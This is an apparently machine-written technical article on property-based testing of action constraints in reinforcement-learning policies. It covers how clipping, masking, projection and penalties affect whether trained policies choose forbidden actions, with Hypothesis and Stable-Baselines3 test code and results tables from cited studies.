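# Property-based testing of action constraints in reinforcement-learning policies

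## Policies, action constraints and property-based tests

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts to get high scores more often. This training produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that takes a description of the current situation and outputs an action. Many policies must obey rules about which actions they may choose. For example, a controller must not request more power than a heater can deliver, and a robot must not drive forward when a wall is in front of it. Property-based testing, a technique from software engineering, is one way to check such a rule. A test program generates many situations, runs the policy on each, and checks every action against the rule.

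### What a policy takes in and puts out

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a guide to reinforcement learning, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The state is a complete description of the world at a given step. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a single number as a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run of the task (an episode), and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. In a driving task, the state might hold the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, the action might be an acceleration, and the reward might be the distance covered minus a penalty for harsh braking.

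The network often receives only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image or a few sensor values. The guide calls this view an observation, though it notes that the usual notation writes "state" for both. A test has to supply whichever of the two the network receives.

The form of the output depends on the kind of action. When there is a finite list of actions, the network gives each one a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

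$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and −1 become probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. When the action is a real number, such as an acceleration, the network usually gives the mean $\mu(s)$ of a Gaussian (a bell curve) for the state $s$. The spread $\sigma(s)$ comes either from a network or from a separate trained parameter that ignores the state, and the program stores its logarithm, because a logarithm can take any value while a spread cannot be negative. The action is then

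$$a = \mu(s) + \sigma(s)\, z$$

where $z$ is random noise with mean 0 and spread 1. An action with several components, such as steering and acceleration, has a mean and a spread for each. Stable-Baselines3's *Probability Distributions*, a page in the documentation of a widely used training library, shows the same pairing of probabilities with discrete actions and a Gaussian with continuous ones.

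A policy that draws its action at random can choose different actions in the same state. Testers often remove this variation. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, makes random policies deterministic by always taking the most likely action. This makes failures easy to reproduce, but it also changes what the test covers. If the action with probability 3.5% above is forbidden, a test of the most likely action will never find it, while a deployed policy that samples will choose it about once in every 28 visits to that state.

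### Action constraints

The simplest action constraint is a fixed range. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) studies hot steel rolling, in which a heated slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it is thin enough. Before each pass, a controller chooses a waiting time, a rolling speed and a height reduction. The reduction can range from 0 to 50 mm, whatever the condition of the slab. The paper's controllers are short Python programs that a language model wrote, but a neural policy for the same mill would face the same limits.

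Other constraints depend on the state. The rolling environment also gives the controller a mask marking the choices that are physically feasible at that moment, so a reduction of 40 mm may lie inside the fixed range and still be forbidden for this slab on this pass. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) formalizes this by giving each state $s$ a feasible set $\mathcal{A}^s(s)$ inside the full action space $\mathcal{A}$, from which the policy must choose. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the example of a robot that can move forward, left or right. It must not choose forward when its distance sensors register an obstacle directly ahead, but it may do so in an open corridor.

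Some rules span several steps. A rate limit, for example, caps how far an action may move from the previous one. If a valve stands at 40 degrees and may turn by at most 5 degrees per step, the permitted settings run from 35 to 45. After a move to 45, they run from 40 to 50. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) deals with limits like this, where the permitted set depends on the previous action. A tester can turn a rate limit into a rule about a single state by adding the previous action to the state. This doesn't work for every rule that spans several steps. "The robot never collides, from any of these starting positions" applies to whole sequences of states, so checking it requires running or modelling the environment.

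For each of these constraints, the tester must decide whether the rule applies to the raw action, which the network proposes, or the executed action, which reaches the environment. The two often differ. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), real systems rarely execute the network's proposal directly. Other code first clips it to the allowed range, masks out forbidden choices, projects it onto the nearest permitted action, or passes it through a separate safety layer. *Basic Usage*, the introduction to Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments, lists a component called ClipAction that does the clipping. In the steel-rolling study, the evaluator clips the controller's choice and enforces the mask before every step.

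Suppose the permitted range is −1 to 1 and the network proposes 1.3, which is clipped to 1.0 before execution. A range test on the executed action passes, as it would for any finite number the network could produce, because it tests the clipping code. A range test on the raw action fails, which shows that the network relies on clipping. Both tests are worth having, but a finding of no violations is evidence about the network's own outputs only if the test checked the raw action.

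### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced property-based testing with QuickCheck, a small tool for Haskell programs. The programmer writes a property, which is an ordinary function that should return true for every input. For example, one property states that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. QuickCheck generates 100 random lists, evaluates the property on each, and prints either that all 100 tests passed or the word "Falsifiable" with the input that broke the property, called a counterexample. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately wrote a false property about reversing two joined lists, QuickCheck found a counterexample on the first try, a pair of lists containing three numbers in total.

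Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form of such a test:

$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

This means that for every input $x$ that satisfies the precondition, the property $P$ holds for $x$ and the program's output. For a policy, $x$ is a state, $f$ is the policy, and $f(x)$ is the action. In the robot example above, the precondition is "there is an obstacle directly ahead" and $P$ is "the action is not forward". A generator produces the states, and an oracle, usually a one-line assertion, checks whether each action passes.

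The oracle needs only the rule, not the best action in each state. It is therefore partial, because it checks only whether the policy obeys that rule. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting routine that loses elements but passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order. Similarly, a policy that outputs zero in every state passes a range test on −1 to 1, even if it is useless.

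Preconditions can weaken a test without the tester noticing. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, with the precondition that the list is already ordered. QuickCheck discarded the random lists that failed the precondition and reported 100 passes. But short lists are far more likely to be in order by chance, and in one run only 19 of the 100 cases had more than one element. They fixed this with a custom generator that builds ordered lists directly. A test of a rule about obstacles straight ahead has the same problem if the generator places obstacles at random and keeps only the few states with one straight ahead.

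Hypothesis is the best-known descendant of QuickCheck for Python, the language of most reinforcement-learning code. Its generators go by the name of strategies, and a marker called `@given` attaches them to a test function, which then runs on 100 generated inputs by default. The following test checks that a driving policy's acceleration stays between −3 and 2 metres per second squared:

```python
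from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.floats(0, 30), st.floats(0, 100))
def test_acceleration_in_range(speed, gap):
    action = policy(speed, gap)
    assert -3.0 <= action <= 2.0
```

The `@given` line is the generator, which draws speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second and gaps from 0 to 100 metres. `policy` returns the mean of the Gaussian as the raw action, so the same state always yields the same number. The last line is the oracle. The test has no precondition because the action range applies in every state. For a rule that applies only at short distances, the tester would either narrow the second strategy or add `assume(gap < 5)`, which discards the other states. The Hypothesis documentation warns against using a plain `return` instead of `assume`, because the library would then count the skipped state as a pass even though the assertion never ran.

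When an assertion fails, Hypothesis shrinks the counterexample by searching for a simpler input that still fails. Its documentation has a test that draws whole numbers from 0 to 200 and asserts that each is below 50. The first failure might be 173, but Hypothesis reports 50, the smallest number that fails. (The QuickCheck of 2000 looked for small counterexamples more crudely, by starting with small inputs and letting them grow.) If the driving policy exceeded 2.0 whenever the gap was above 80 metres, at any speed, shrinking would tend towards a report such as speed 0 and gap 81. An engineer can learn more from that than from two long decimals, because it suggests that the failure depends on the gap rather than the speed. The Hypothesis project explains that shrunk inputs follow the same rules as generated ones, so the simplified state stays within the ranges that the tester set.

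A test can fail even when the policy is not faulty. Naziri and colleagues call a failure a false alarm when the input was invalid or when the program was never meant to guarantee the property. For example, a violation at a speed of 30 with a gap of 0 may not matter if that combination can never occur on the road.

### How this differs from other checks

A hand-written unit test fixes an input and the expected output, such as an acceleration of 0.5 at speed 10 and gap 20. Sakuma, Osborne and Elmer (2026), in *Hypothesis-awkward*, describe two weaknesses of such tests. The fixed inputs can miss unusual cases, and a developer (or an AI coding agent) can fit the code to the inputs in the test file without making it correct for others. Their property-based tests of Awkward Array, a Python library for irregular data, had found 37 bugs by September 2026 while covering fewer than 20 of its roughly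 130 operations. Unusual inputs such as empty lists triggered most of the bugs. This result concerns conventional code and doesn't show that neural policies fail in equally guessable places. A policy can also be fitted to its tests, since anyone can add the states in a test file to the training data.

*ProbTest* (2025), which presents a tool for testing programs that behave randomly, says that traditional unit tests don't apply to reinforcement-learning agents at all, because the environment is random. This is a fair objection to tests that play out an episode, since one starting state can lead to many endings. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* handles this by fixing the simulator's random numbers in each test case, and its oracle then passes or fails the whole sequence of states. A test of a single action avoids the problem because it calls the policy once and never runs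 the environment.

Average return, the usual measure of a policy's quality, is a poor guide to whether the policy keeps to its limits. In the steel-rolling study, the best controller from the language-model search had a mean reward of 60.9 over 81 test cases, compared with 46.7 for a simple hand-written controller. But it exceeded the mill's force and torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the simple one. The reward subtracted points for each excess, but the controller gained more points from better temperature control than it lost to these penalties. Force and torque are consequences of an action, not part of it, so these excesses are not strictly forbidden actions. Penalties for forbidden actions could be outweighed in the same way, so average return can rise even as violations become more common.

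Formal verification, a mathematical check of every state in a defined region, is the method most similar to property-based testing. Marzari and colleagues define the problem with the same two parts, a precondition that selects a region of inputs and a condition on the policy's output. The verifier must then establish whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden action, including inputs that no generator would draw. A property-based test checks the condition only at the points it draws, whether 100 or 10,000. One counterexample refutes the property. He, Liu and Chen (2026) write in *From Prose to Properties* that when every case passes, the result is evidence for those cases only. A policy that breaks its limit in a narrow band of speeds and gaps will pass the driving test above if none of the 100 draws lands in that band.

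## Why trained policies select forbidden actions

Training largely determines whether a policy has a band of states in which it breaks its limit, and how wide that band is. Each training update follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to raise the expected return, and how fast the return would rise. An action constraint can therefore shape a policy only if it affects the return or the gradient, and in several common set-ups it affects neither. A trained policy can come to choose forbidden actions in at least six ways, and several can occur in the same policy.

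### Clipping hides the excess

If an environment silently clips raw actions to the earlier range of −1 to 1, raw actions of 1 and 5 are both executed as 1, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Nothing in the training data favours 1 over 5, so if the network's output has drifted to 5, no update brings it back.

Clipping can even make overshooting pay. Suppose that the reward equals the executed action, and that the policy draws its raw action from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and spread 0.3. The expected reward is then roughly

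$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(1,\ \mu + 0.3z)\right]$$

because the lower limit hardly matters here. With a mean of exactly 1, half of the draws fall below the limit and the average reward is 0.88. With a mean of 1.3 it is 0.975, and with a mean of 1.6 it is 0.997. Training therefore moves the mean past the limit. A smaller spread would give the same benefit, but many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring, and this stops the spread from shrinking to nothing.

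The effect matters most when the best executed action lies at the end of the range, which is common. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why with a result from optimal control theory. They consider systems in which the action enters linearly, so that the state changes at the rate $f(s) + g(s)a$, and rewards that depend only on the state. At each moment the best action is the one that maximizes

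$$p^{\top} g(s)\, a \quad \text{for } -1 \le a \le 1$$

where $p$ measures how much a small change in the state is worth over the rest of the task. This is a straight line in $a$, so its highest point is at −1 or 1 unless the slope happens to be zero. Engineers call a controller that switches between the two ends a bang-bang controller. If each action costs an amount proportional to its size, the best action is −1, 0 or 1. If the cost grows with the square of the action, the best action generally lies somewhere in between.

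Seyde and colleagues then checked whether trained policies behave this way. They used four training algorithms on simulated tasks, such as making a model cheetah run, and compared the usual Gaussian policy with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each action component. The restricted policy generally did about as well. They also recorded 1,000 steps of the Gaussian policies trained with one of the algorithms, and on several tasks these policies mostly chose the extremes too. On a task of swinging up a pole and then balancing it, with a penalty on large actions, the policy used extreme actions for the swing and near-zero actions for the balancing.

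Those histograms show actions at the edge of the range, not beyond it, so they don't measure violations. They do suggest that a trained policy's preferred action is often so close to the limit that a small error or a little noise can push it over.

### Random draws cross the limit

A Gaussian policy can sample forbidden actions even when its mean is permitted, because a Gaussian distribution is unbounded. If the permitted maximum is 1 and the policy gives a mean of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample exceeds the maximum whenever the standard normal noise $z$ is above $(1 - 0.9)/0.3 \approx 0.33$, which happens in about 37% of samples. A test that checks only the mean, as the driving test did, would miss these violations.

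When a policy samples actions from a Gaussian distribution, the share that exceeds a limit depends on how many standard deviations the mean is from that limit. If the mean is two standard deviations below the maximum, about 2.3% of samples exceed it. If the mean is at the maximum, half do. Violations are more common when an action has several components. If each of six joints independently exceeds its limit in 2.3% of samples, about 13% of the combined actions break at least one limit.

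Softmax has a similar problem with discrete actions. An exponential is never zero, so every unmasked action has some probability, however low its score, and training cannot rule out a forbidden action without a mask. In a choice between two actions whose scores differ by 10, the lower-scoring one still has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A controller that makes ten such choices a second would select it about once every 37 minutes.

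For continuous actions, a common remedy is to pass the network's number $u$ through the hyperbolic tangent, which turns any finite number into one between −1 and 1. A program can then rescale the result to any fixed range from $l$ to $h$:

$$a = \frac{h + l}{2} + \frac{h - l}{2} \tanh(u)$$

For the driving policy, whose acceleration must stay between −3 and 2, this gives $a = -0.5 + 2.5\tanh(u)$. An output of $u = 0.5$ becomes about 0.66, and an output of $u = 50$ becomes 2.0. The formula keeps the action within the limits for any weights and in every state, including states that never came up in training. The program must add the random noise before squashing, because noise added afterwards can still push the action past a limit. With the right order, a range test should fail only if someone wrote the wrong limits into the formula or the network produced an invalid number (for example, a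 "not a number" value after a division by zero).

With fixed $l$ and $h$, the same formula does not enforce a limit that depends on the state. Squashing the rate-limited valve's setting to its full range, say 0 to 90 degrees, would still allow a jump from 40 to 60. The program could recompute $l$ and $h$ in each state, but only if the permitted set is an interval whose ends it can calculate.

Some permitted sets don't have this shape. Lin, Hung and colleagues, in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, a paper from 2021, trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, under the constraint

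$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} |v_i w_i| \le 20$$

where $v_i$ is the action for joint $i$ and $w_i$ is the speed at which that joint is turning. The constraint stands for a limit on total power. If every $v_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and every joint turns at a speed of 3, full effort on all six joints gives 18, which is permitted. At a speed of 5 the same action gives 30, which is forbidden. Each component is within its own range in both cases, so a separate tanh for each component cannot enforce the rule.

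### Penalties put a price on violations

The most direct way to include a constraint in training is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks it. This doesn't rule out forbidden actions, because a violation can still add more reward than the penalty removes, as happened with excess force in the steel-rolling study.

Increasing the penalty for forbidden actions rules out violations only if the penalty exceeds the largest gain available from a violation in any state, and that gain is usually unknown. Large penalties also make exploration harder. Early in training most actions are close to random, so a policy can incur many penalties before it finds its first reward, and it may then learn to do almost nothing. Seyde and colleagues describe a related trade-off in which penalizing large actions reduces the use of extreme actions but also hinders exploration by Gaussian policies.

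Lin and colleagues tried a penalty that grew with the distance between the raw action and the nearest permitted one. In a task about distributing 150 bikes among five stations, policies trained with and without the penalty had similar returns and broke the constraints about equally often. In a second task, assigning data traffic to network links with limited capacity, the penalty helped in only some of the five training runs. Those runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a policy trained with the penalty mostly obeys its constraints can depend on the seed.

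Another approach limits violations on average. Let $c_t$ be 1 when the action at step $t$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The constraint is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the allowance and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the weights add up to 100 over a very long run, so an allowance of 1 permits a forbidden action in 1% of steps. The average also says nothing about where the violations occur. If 1% of steps take place with an obstacle directly ahead, a robot could drive forward in every one of them and still stay within its allowance.

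Lin and colleagues included FOCOPS, an algorithm for limits that apply on average, in their HalfCheetah experiment. Its raw actions broke the power limit in about 15% of training steps, compared with more than 75% for three standard algorithms without an average limit (PPO, TRPO and SAC). The average limit therefore seems to have reduced violations considerably, but FOCOPS wasn't designed for rules that must hold at every step, and 15% is far too high for such a rule.

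### Masks remove the gradient

A mask prevents forbidden actions directly. Before the softmax, the program replaces each forbidden action's score with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability practically zero. The drawback is that training then has no direct effect on the network's own score for that action.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show this with a small example. A policy has four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$, and its only parameters are their four scores, all equal to 1. Each action therefore has a probability of 0.25. The episode ends after one action, and the reward is always 1. Suppose the policy draws $a_0$. The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action, multiplied by the return, is $1 - p$ for the chosen action and $-p$ for each of the others:

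$$[0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25]$$

The update raises the score of $a_0$ and lowers the other three. Now suppose that $a_2$ is forbidden and the program masks it. The three remaining actions have a probability of 0.33 each, and the gradient after drawing $a_0$ becomes

$$[0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33]$$

The third entry is zero because the mask has replaced the network's score for $a_2$ with a constant. The network could score $a_2$ at 1 or at 50, and the masked policy would behave the same. Without a mask, the policy would sometimes draw $a_2$, and a reward of −1 for doing so would produce the gradient $[0.25, 0.25, -0.75, 0.25]$, which pushes the score for $a_2$ strongly downwards. A masked policy never draws $a_2$, so it never gets that update.

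A policy trained with an action mask can select forbidden actions without it even if the training was correct. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so training improves how the network acts with the mask. A test of the raw action examines the network alone, which training never optimized to act without its mask.

After the mask is removed, the policy still favors some actions over others, because softmax depends on the differences between scores. In the example, the gradient's entries for the three permitted actions add up to zero, so repeated updates can raise $a_0$ only by lowering $a_1$ and $a_3$. After some training, the scores might be 3, 0, 1 and 0, with $a_2$ still at its starting value. The masked policy chooses $a_0$ with a probability of 91%. Without the mask, $a_2$ has a probability of 11%, more than $a_1$ and $a_3$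 combined. A test that checks only the most likely action would still pass, because $a_0$ has the highest score.

The number of forbidden actions also matters. With 574 of them, each still scoring 1, a single permitted action scoring 3 would have a probability of just over 1%. Together, the forbidden actions would have nearly all the probability, even though each is less likely than the permitted one.

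In a real network, actions share most of their weights, so the score of a masked action still changes during training as a side effect of updates for other actions. These updates carry no direct information about whether the masked action is permitted. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's internal features (the values in its last layer before the scores) in states where an action is valid with those in states where it is invalid. After training with masks, the correlation between the two was close to 0.8, so the network represented both kinds of state in much the same way. Also training the network to predict which actions were valid lowered the correlation to about 0.4. The policy then scored 43.2 using its own predictions as a mask, compared with 43.9 using the true mask.

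### Masked policies without their masks

Huang and Ontañón also measured how trained policies behave when the mask is removed. Their experiment is several years old and used small networks trained for 500,000 steps, so its numbers may not apply to current policies. It is still useful because they counted forbidden choices directly.

The policies played μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, on square maps of four sizes. They earned 1 point each time a worker harvested a resource and another when it brought the resource back to base. An episode lasted at most 200 steps. Each action had eight parts, including which cell to command, what kind of action to take, and in which direction. Usually the policy had only two units it could command, a base and a worker, each in its own cell. A random choice of cell would therefore be valid 12.5% of the time on the 4×4 map, but only about 0.35% of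 the time on the 24×24 map.

Huang and Ontañón trained some policies with a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action, and others with a mask. They then ran the masked policies again without the mask. The results are averages over four training runs, and the last column is the number of attempts to command a cell with no valid unit.

| Map | Best return with any penalty setting | Return with mask | Return after removing mask | Invalid selections per episode after removing mask |
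|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 63.6 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 128.8 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165.1 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150.1 |

With the mask, the policies reached a return of 40 on every map. Without it, they made between 64 and 165 invalid selections per episode. On the 16×16 map, they selected a cell with no valid unit in more than four in five steps. On the 4×4 map, they made 64 invalid selections per episode and also tried about 18 times to command units that weren't theirs.

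Huang and Ontañón emphasize that these policies still behaved usefully without the mask, and the returns support this. Even on the largest map, the policies chose valid cells much more often than chance would predict. Their assessment is fair when policies are evaluated by return, but the same policies fail badly when tested against a rule that must hold at every step.

The penalties worked well only on the smallest map, where a penalty of −0.01 led to a return of 40 with 0.02 invalid selections per episode. On the larger maps, no penalty produced an average return above 1. Most of the penalized policies made almost no invalid selections, but they also learned almost nothing about harvesting. A test of the raw action on the 24×24 map would therefore pass a policy trained with a penalty of −0.1, whose return was 0.25, and fail the masked policy, whose return was 40 with its mask on and 17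 without it. Both results would be correct, but a buyer couldn't use them to choose between the policies.

The mask in this experiment covered which unit to command and which target to attack, but not the direction of a move or the type of unit to produce. The policies could therefore still choose some invalid actions with the mask on, and the table probably understates the total number of invalid actions with it off. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) later compared partial and full masks in the complete game. Masking only the type of action made little difference to how well the policies played, while also masking the details of each action improved their play considerably. A tester should therefore check which parts of the action a policy's mask covers.

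Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant that chose actions with the mask but calculated the gradient as if there were no mask. In the four-action example, this would lower the score of $a_2$ by 0.25 instead of leaving it unchanged. Policies trained this way also achieved high returns, but they changed much more from one update to the next, which could make training unstable on harder tasks. Huang and Ontañón didn't report how often these policies selected invalid actions once the mask was removed, so it's unclear whether the extra gradient would have made such selections less frequent.

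More recently, Liu (2026) also switched off a constraint after training, in *Auditability Is Not One Property*. Liu trained policies on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole by moving left or right and the maximum return is 500. During training, a program extracted rules from each policy's past behaviour, such as "move left in this group of states", and masked out the other action. These rules were habits rather than safety limits, but the mask worked the same way as one that enforces a limit.

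Each rule left only one permitted action, so the gradient on masked steps was zero. The mask gives that action a probability of 1 whatever the scores are, so the logarithm of its probability is always 0. In the four-action example, a mask that left only $a_0$ would give a gradient of $[0, 0, 0, 0]$. Between 37% and 74% of the training steps in Liu's runs were masked in this way and contributed nothing to the policy's training.

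Networks trained with a mask that enforced the rules often still favoured the actions it had forbidden. On average, policies trained without the mask chose the same action as their own extracted rules in 88.7% of the states that the rules covered, compared with 67.6% for policies trained with it. The masked policy matched its rules less often in all eight pairs of runs. CartPole has only two actions, so in the remaining third of these states the network favoured the one that its mask had forbidden. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since each policy was measured against its own rules and in the states that it visited.

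Returns were less consistent. The constrained policies averaged 271.6 with the rules on and 225.1 with the rules off, compared with 327.0 for policies that had never had the rules. But one constrained policy scored 96.1 with its rules and 486.4 without them. Switching off a constraint can raise the return, so a tester can't use a fall in return in place of counting forbidden actions. These results come from eight runs on one very simple task. On Liu's second task, every policy scored the minimum whether or not it was trained with the mask, so that task adds no evidence about how removing the rules affects returns.

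### Projection can cancel the gradient

Projection restricts continuous actions much as a mask restricts discrete ones. If it happens outside the network, training has the same problem as with clipping, because many raw actions can lead to the same executed action.

Some systems instead build the projection into the network as a final layer, so that training can calculate how a change in the weights affects the executed action. Lin and colleagues identified a flaw in this design that they call the zero-gradient problem. In their simplest example, an action must not be negative, so the projection is

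$$a = \max(0, x)$$

where $x$ is the raw action. If $x = -2$, the executed action is 0. If a small update changed $x$ to −1.9, the executed action would still be 0. The slope of the projection is zero everywhere below the limit, and since training multiplies by this slope, the whole gradient for that state is zero. The raw action stays at −2 unless an update for some other state happens to move it. The problem tends to be worst early in training, when raw actions are often far from the permitted set.

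When an action has more than one component, the gradient may not vanish entirely, but it can still lack the part that would bring the raw action back into the permitted region. Lin and colleagues trained Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, under the constraint $u_1^2 + u_2^2 \le 0.05$, which permits a disc with a radius of about 0.22. If the network proposes (0.5, 0), projection shortens it to (0.22, 0). Changing the proposal to (0.6, 0) or (0.4, 0) leaves the executed action the same, while changing it to (0.5, 0.1) alters the executed action's direction. Training can therefore turn the proposed action towards a better direction, but the gradient provides no signal to shorten it.

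Lin and colleagues measured the zero-gradient problem in the bike-sharing task by recording the gradient on both sides of the projection layer. The gradient was always non-zero for the executed action but mostly close to zero for the raw action, and the policy hardly improved. Training worked somewhat better when they placed the projection outside the network, but most raw actions still broke the constraints. PPO, TRPO and SAC with outside projection proposed forbidden actions at almost every step of training on Reacher, although every executed action was permitted.

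*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) reports similar measurements across more tasks and methods, giving the percentage of training steps in which the action was forbidden before projection. DPre+ and SPre+ combine outside projection with a penalty for violations. NFW is Lin and colleagues' method for avoiding the zero-gradient problem. FlowPG and the paper's new method, CV-Flow, both add a network that converts the policy's output into a permitted action. In the task names, R, H, W and HC stand for the simulated robots Reacher, Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, and the letters after the first plus sign identify the constraint.

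| Task | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFW | FlowPG | CV-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R+D | 98.15 | 97.03 | 95.50 | 24.79 | 0.01 |
| H+D | 74.10 | 77.72 | 74.89 | 32.29 | 2.18 |
| R+L2 | 82.51 | 16.47 | 22.71 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| H+M | 3.67 | 3.25 | 4.45 | 4.93 | 0.25 |
| H+O+S | 42.44 | 7.83 | 2.14 | 53.91 | 2.42 |
| W+M | 30.55 | 11.70 | 4.50 | 16.40 | 2.41 |
| W+O+S | 84.89 | 20.44 | 3.00 | 47.80 | 1.55 |
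| HC+O | 73.57 | 46.66 | 9.73 | 61.10 | 5.04 |

Violation rates vary widely, even for a single method. SPre+ ranges from about 3% to 97%, despite its penalty. NFW does well on most tasks but exceeds 74% on R+D and H+D. In these two tasks, the permitted set isn't convex, so a straight line between two permitted actions can pass through forbidden ones. Lin and colleagues designed the method assuming convex sets, which may explain the difference. A low violation rate under one constraint is therefore weak evidence that the same training method will have a low rate under another.

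CV-Flow has the lowest rate on six of the eight tasks. It starts from a measure of how far an action breaks the constraints. If the rules have the form $g_i(a, s) \le 0$ and $h_j(a, s) = 0$, the measure is essentially

$$\mathrm{CV}(a, s) = \sum_i \max(g_i(a, s), 0) + \sum_j \max(|h_j(a, s)| - \epsilon,\ 0)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. It is zero for permitted actions and grows with the size of the violation. Before reinforcement learning begins, Brahmanage and colleagues train a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns simple random noise $\hat{a}$ into actions $f(\hat{a}, s)$. It minimizes

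$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, \mathrm{CV}(f(\hat{a}, s), s) - \log\left|\det J_f(\hat{a}; s)\right|\right]$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1,000. The first term penalizes forbidden actions. The second, which measures how much the flow stretches its input, favours outputs that are spread out, so that the flow covers most of the permitted set instead of producing a single safe action. They then freeze the flow and train the policy to choose its input. Nearly every input leads to a permitted action, so the policy can explore without much need for correction, and projection fixes the few actions that are still forbidden.

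Even with this method, up to 5% of actions need correction, because the flow only approximates the permitted set. A tester should apply the rule to the flow's output, since the policy's own output is a code that the flow translates into an action.

All these percentages describe training, which includes deliberate random exploration and the early stages, when the policy still performs poorly. A finished policy might break its constraints less often, but the table doesn't show how much less, so a tester still has to measure the violation rate of the policy that will be deployed.

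### Rare and unvisited states

Even a well-designed penalty affects training only in the states that the policy reaches. If a robot never had an obstacle directly ahead during training, it was never penalized for moving forward in that situation. Its action there depends on what it learned in other states, because the policy uses the same weights in every state.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe this influence mathematically. They write the score of action $a$ in state $s$ as $\phi(s)^{\top} w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features that the network calculates for the state and $w_a$ is a list of weights for the action. An update in a visited state $s$ that changes $w_a$ by $\delta\, \phi(s)$ also changes the score in an unvisited state $s^*$ by

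$$\delta\, \phi(s^*)^{\top} \phi(s)$$

The more similar the features of the two states are, the more of the change carries over.

Their main example is a corridor with a staircase at the end. Descending is useless everywhere except at the staircase. An unmasked policy learns to move right along the corridor, and its score for descending falls a little with each update. Since the staircase has similar features, the score falls there too, before the policy has ever reached it. If there are $n$ actions with equal starting probabilities, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of descending at the staircase is at most

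$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $K$ adds up the downward effects of all the updates so far. With ten actions and $K = 3$, this is about 0.5%. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that forbidden actions are always worse than the best permitted one. Their measurements suggest that deep networks do have the necessary similarity between states, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 during training.

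In this example the policy avoids a permitted action, which no test of forbidden actions would catch. The same equation implies that a policy can also select a forbidden action. Suppose the corridor ends in a pit instead of a staircase, so moving right is forbidden in the last cell. Training raises the score for moving right in every other cell. If the score rises by 5 in the corridor and 80% of that carries over, it rises by 4 at the edge of the pit. If the three other actions each score 0, the policy then moves into the pit with a probability of about 95%. Zabounidis and colleagues prove their bound only for permitted actions that become too rare, so this second case is an inference from their model, not a measured result.

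Constraints applied during training can further reduce the variety of states a policy visits. In seven of the eight pairs of runs in Liu's experiment, the masked policy visited a narrower range of states during training than the unmasked one. In one pair, the effective number of distinct state groups was 91 without the mask and 45 with it. A mask also keeps the policy out of any state that it could reach only through a forbidden action. If the mask later fails, a single forbidden action can take the policy into a state where it has had no training, and where its next action may also be forbidden.

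## Writing an action constraint as a testable property

Clipping, masking and projection can hide a network's forbidden actions from a test. Before writing any assertion, the tester therefore has to decide where in the program to read the action.

### Where to read the action

In Stable-Baselines3, users normally get an action by calling `predict()`, which is the wrong place to test the network because it changes continuous actions after the network produces them. According to *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*, `predict()` rescales the action from −1 to 1 to the environment's own range if the policy squashes its output with tanh, and otherwise clips the action to that range. For policies trained with PPO, it clips by default.

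The code below reads the driving policy's action in both places, assuming that the policy was trained with PPO and outputs metres per second squared:

```python
policy.set_training_mode(False)
obs_tensor, _ = policy.obs_to_tensor(obs)
dist = policy.get_distribution(obs_tensor)
raw = dist.get_actions(deterministic=True).item()
executed = policy.predict(obs, deterministic=True)[0].item()

assert -3.0 <= executed <= 2.0   # tests the clipping
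assert -3.0 <= raw <= 2.0        # tests the network
```

The first assertion would pass even if the network output 1,000 in every state. The opening line is there because `predict()` takes the network out of training mode but `get_distribution()` doesn't, and some networks behave differently in training mode.

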